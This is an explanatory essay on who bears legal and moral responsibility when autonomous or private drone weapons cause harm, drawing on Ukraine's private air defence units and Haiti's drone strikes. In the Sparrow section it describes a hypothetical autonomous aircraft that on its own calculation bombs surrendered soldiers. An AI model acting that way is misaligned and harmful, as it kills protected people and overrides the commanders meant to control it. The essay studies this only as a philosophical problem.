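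The European Union's new product liability directive makes some claims against manufacturers easier to prove. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects they introduce through updates, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. This could include an owner who turns an interceptor into an attack drone. How courts would apply these rules to weapons is uncertain.

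American law gives military suppliers a defence that suppliers to private customers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A company that sells armed drones to homeowners has no such government approval to rely on. A supplier that keeps a veto over some uses, as Anthropic tried to do, might also find it harder to deny involvement in the uses it allows.

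### Four suspects and no liable party

Suppose investigators of the air-ambulance crash are sure that exactly one party was careless but don't know which. On the evidence, there is a 30% chance that it was the manufacturer, 30% the officer, 25% the electricity company and 15% the launch crew. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so the families would lose against all four, even though one of them was at fault. A criminal court would require much stronger proof.

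Judges sometimes help victims in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward a third. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell which of them had fired it. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both had to pay. The drone case differs because three of the four parties did nothing wrong, whereas both hunters had been careless.

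Responsibility for harm is easier to assign if one party builds, maintains and fires the weapon. This is a reason to favour an army that does all three itself, but also a manufacturer that operates its own drones. Dividing control among several parties may prevent one of them from abusing it, but it also lets each of them blame the others for harm.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody to blame even when investigators know every fact. He starts from the principle that people may fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would take too many resources.

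Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, they can't predict its choices, and he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not control its decision. The aircraft itself can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical. He compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently of the adults in charge but is not fully responsible either.

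His aircraft is far more capable than current weapons such as the Harpy, which has no reasons for attacking a radar. A user who releases a weapon without knowing roughly what it will do is at fault for releasing it. That answer covers many cases, but not that of a careful officer whose weapon has passed honest tests and still kills a family.

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), replies that Sparrow is wrong to look for one fully responsible party. He argues that armies already share responsibility among the people who set the limits within which soldiers act, and could do the same for machines. This is a reasonable moral view, but a court still has to decide how much each person is liable for, which brings back the problem of the four suspects.

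Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons to other engineered products, which are all built to standards that allow some failures. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Blame depends on whether the standard was fair to the people who bore the risk. On this view, officials who accept a certain rate of unintended attacks are responsible for that rate, though not necessarily for each death. The Pentagon directive's failure to define "acceptable levels" is therefore a serious omission. A private owner of an autonomous weapon would set the acceptable rate alone, without the agreement of the neighbours who bear the risk.

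Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims' families would then know who was responsible, and the volunteer would have a strong reason to insist on good tests. But it seems unjust to imprison people for events they couldn't have prevented, and a powerful government could always find a scapegoat to accept the responsibility.

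### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts much of Sparrow's worry but not his conclusion. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases. She notes that when machines caused new kinds of accident during the Industrial Revolution, courts developed tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. She proposes "war torts", for which the state would be liable even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In a 2022 article, she extends the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Victims would have to prove only that the state's operation caused their loss, not that anyone was at fault.

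Under a 1972 convention, a launching state is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. The convention also makes states liable for private launches from their territory, which gives governments a reason to license rocket companies and make them buy insurance. A similar rule for drones would let a country permit private interceptors while allowing victims to claim compensation from the state, even if the owner was bankrupt.

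Liability without fault can also make owners more careful. Suppose an interceptor will cause $1 million of damage unless its owner buys a better identification system for $400,000. If victims can prove carelessness only one time in five, the owner expects to pay $200,000 and has no financial reason to buy the system. If the owner has to pay regardless of fault, they expect to pay $1 million, so buying the system saves money.

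This incentive is weaker for a state, because the treasury pays rather than the officer who ordered the attack. A rich government might treat compensation as one more cost of war, which is why Crootof wants war torts to supplement criminal trials, not replace them. Victims still have to show whose weapon it was. Governments that can't agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons are also unlikely to volunteer to pay for the harm they cause.

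### Ukraine's private air defence

Ukraine is the best current example of private ownership under state command. In November 2025 its government began letting companies form and pay for their own air defence groups. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine approves more than 80 companies for private air defense* lists the eligible companies as including providers of electricity, water, transport and communications, and security firms that protect other businesses. A company applies to the defence ministry and then agrees with the air force on how its unit will operate.

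The ministry's figures show rapid growth on paper. The June figure comes from Censor.NET's *30 companies have been granted permission to establish private air defense units*, and the latest comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry*.

| 2026 | Authorised companies | Aerial targets destroyed since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 14 | Several |
| June | 30 | More than 20 |
| Mid-July | 51 | More than 50 |
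| Mid-September | 81 | Not given |
| Mid-October | Nearly 100 | More than 60 |

Fighting strength has grown much more slowly than the number of companies, which almost doubled between July and October. The units seem to have shot down only about ten more targets in that time. In mid-October there were about 50 groups, and only six companies had groups on combat missions. Russia sent 310 attack drones on the night of November 4 alone, according to UA.News' *Private air defense organizations will be able to deploy aircraft*. Mukhina reports that the interceptor maker Wild Hornets says its own unit has downed more than 50 Shaheds. But Wild Hornets received private air defence status only around the beginning of October, so most of those interceptions probably came earlier.

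The programme requires staff, who are civilians, to be trained and certified. At one firm, Carmine Sky, recruits take a polygraph test before they start and again every quarter, The Straits Times reports. Another, Gvardiia, needs about three weeks to train someone with no experience as an interceptor pilot. These are the companies' own accounts, and other firms may be less strict. In November the government lowered the minimum age from 21 to 18.

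The units use interceptor drones and automated turrets with heavy machine guns. The air force assigns their targets, and a company can buy its equipment or borrow it from military stocks. The November changes also let companies guard other firms' property under contract and lend each other equipment with the air force's consent. A single interceptor could therefore belong to one company, be on loan to a second, protect a third and fire at a target assigned by the air force.

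It is much less clear who would pay if the drone crashed into a flat. The Kyiv Independent noted in March that there was little public information on how the units work and are funded, and that the ministry had not answered its questions. The ministry stressed in the November announcement that the military stays in command, but neither the UA.News report nor Babel's *The government has expanded the capabilities of private air defense* mentions compensation or insurance. Individual contracts may cover this. Ukraine's civil code also makes whoever lawfully holds dangerous equipment liable without proof of fault, with narrow exceptions. A company could argue that it fired because the air force told it to, and the air force could argue that the company had maintained the drone badly.

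The coverage so far mentions no civilian whom one of these units killed, so the arrangement hasn't faced that test.

### Haiti's explosive drones

In 2025 Haiti's Prime Minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a task force against the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. It works with Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus sent nearly 200 people on a one-year contract, and that the task force is outside the normal oversight of the National Police. The task force's quadcopters carry explosives, but human pilots fly them using live video, so they are not autonomous weapons.

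Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 1, 2025, and January 21, 2026. The dead include 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly didn't belong to criminal groups. On September 20, 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang was about to hand out presents to children. It killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and an adult who was not in a gang.

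These are minimum figures. *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (Il Post, 2026) cites relatives and gang members who said the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have a reason to exaggerate, but the government can't credibly correct them without investigating. The article's average of almost nine deaths per drone is probably a misreading, since an operation can involve several drones. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Isenberg, 2026) repeats a CNN count of more than 2,000 strikes by October.

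Drones in Haiti killed 41 people outside the gangs and injured 28 in the first three months of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's office there. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports nine killed or injured in the next quarter, six of them children. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports at least four killed and ten injured from July to September. Casualties may have fallen after the first quarter because pilots became more careful, as an American colonel told Congress in July, or because they attacked less often. Il Post says strikes slowed after gangs left some central districts.

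In the first quarter of 2026, BINUH recorded 1,149 deaths in security operations, 626 of them in ground operations and the other 523 in drone operations. About 25% of those killed on the ground were not gang members, compared with about 8% of those killed in drone operations. This is the best evidence in favour of the drones, but it depends heavily on who was counted as a gang member, and no court had tried the people who died.

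Whether the strikes were lawful depends partly on which law applies. Colonel Justin Gorkowski, who helps oversee American support for a separate UN-backed force in Haiti, called it "a war situation", according to The Straits Times' *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*. In a war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Human Rights Watch applies the rules for police, who may deliberately kill only when strictly necessary to protect life, and concludes that many strikes appear to be extrajudicial killings. The UN human rights office said some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings (UNOG Newsroom's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*). Its chief had already called the strikes disproportionate and likely unlawful (The Straits Times' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including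 60 civilians*).

No investigation of the drone deaths appears to have begun. BINUH said in its report on the last quarter of 2025 that it had no information about any investigation, and said the same in its next report. The UN human rights office found no sign of a judicial investigation, according to Global Issues' *Haitian gangs expand reach as police are accused of ‘summary executions’* (2026). The Curaçao Chronicle reports that the office also found that no accountability mechanism appeared to exist.

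### Ownership and the order to fire

| | Ukraine's private air defence | Haiti's task force |
|---|---|---|
| Private role | Companies own or borrow the weapons and staff the units | Contractors support or carry out the strikes |
| Who decides to fire | The air force | The government has not published the command structure |
| Usual target | Russian drones | People and vehicles |
| Reported result | More than 60 aerial targets destroyed | At least 1,243 people killed by January 2026 |
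| Investigations | No reported civilian death to investigate | None known into the drone deaths |

The Ukrainian arrangement suggests that responsibility can be clear even when weapons are privately owned, if everyone knows who has authority to fire. The air force chooses the targets, so it can't easily blame a company for a wrong choice. In Haiti, outsiders know that the prime minister created the task force, but not whether a police officer or a contractor approves each strike. This uncertainty makes it much harder to prosecute an individual, though the state is probably still responsible under international law because it hired the contractors to do its work.

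Two cases can't prove that separating ownership from authority to fire caused the difference. Ukrainian companies shoot at machines, so even a bad decision usually kills nobody, but Haiti's pilots attack people in crowded neighbourhoods. Ukraine also has a working air force, while Haiti's government doesn't control much of its capital. Only six Ukrainian companies were on combat missions in October, so there have been few chances for a disaster. In both countries the state formally holds the authority to fire, so neither case shows what happens when private owners decide for themselves.

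A better test would be to compare Ukraine's private units with army units that use the same interceptors in the same region. Another test will come if a private unit kills someone and the air force and the company have to agree on who pays.

### When the state won't investigate itself

Central command gives victims one obvious party to hold responsible, but the people who gave the orders may also control the investigation. A prosecutor has little reason to protect a farmer whose drone kills a neighbour, but may have good reasons not to investigate the prime minister's task force.

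In the first quarter of 2026, UN monitors recorded 40 alleged executions and attempted executions by Haitian police officers, and the police inspectorate appears to have opened investigations into all of them, according to BINUH. Those investigations may not lead to convictions, and the UN recorded 44 such cases between July and September. But the officers at least answer to an inspectorate, whereas the task force's strikes have led to no known investigation, even though it is also under central command.

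Foreign governments could intervene. The United States licensed Vectus to export its services, but a State Department official told Reuters in July that it did not oversee the company's operations. Gorkowski told Congress that he believed the necessary oversight was in place, although he didn't know the civilian death toll.

American courts have punished contractors before. In 2007 Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Iraq couldn't try them, because occupation rules gave foreign contractors immunity. A jury in Washington convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Haiti hasn't ratified the ICC's statute, but families could still take their case to the Inter-American human rights system. Its court can order Haiti to investigate and pay compensation, though it can't convict anyone.

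Even a state that investigates may not punish anyone. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted its mistake after journalists challenged its account. It offered the family compensation but disciplined nobody. The family still got more from a central command than Haitian families have, largely because reporters could reach the site and officials had to answer to Congress.

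Central command helps victims mainly when outsiders can demand its records. Human Rights Watch has asked Haiti's government to publish the command structure for its drone strikes and the contractors' role in them. The government could do this without a new treaty or court, and victims' families would know whom to name in a complaint.
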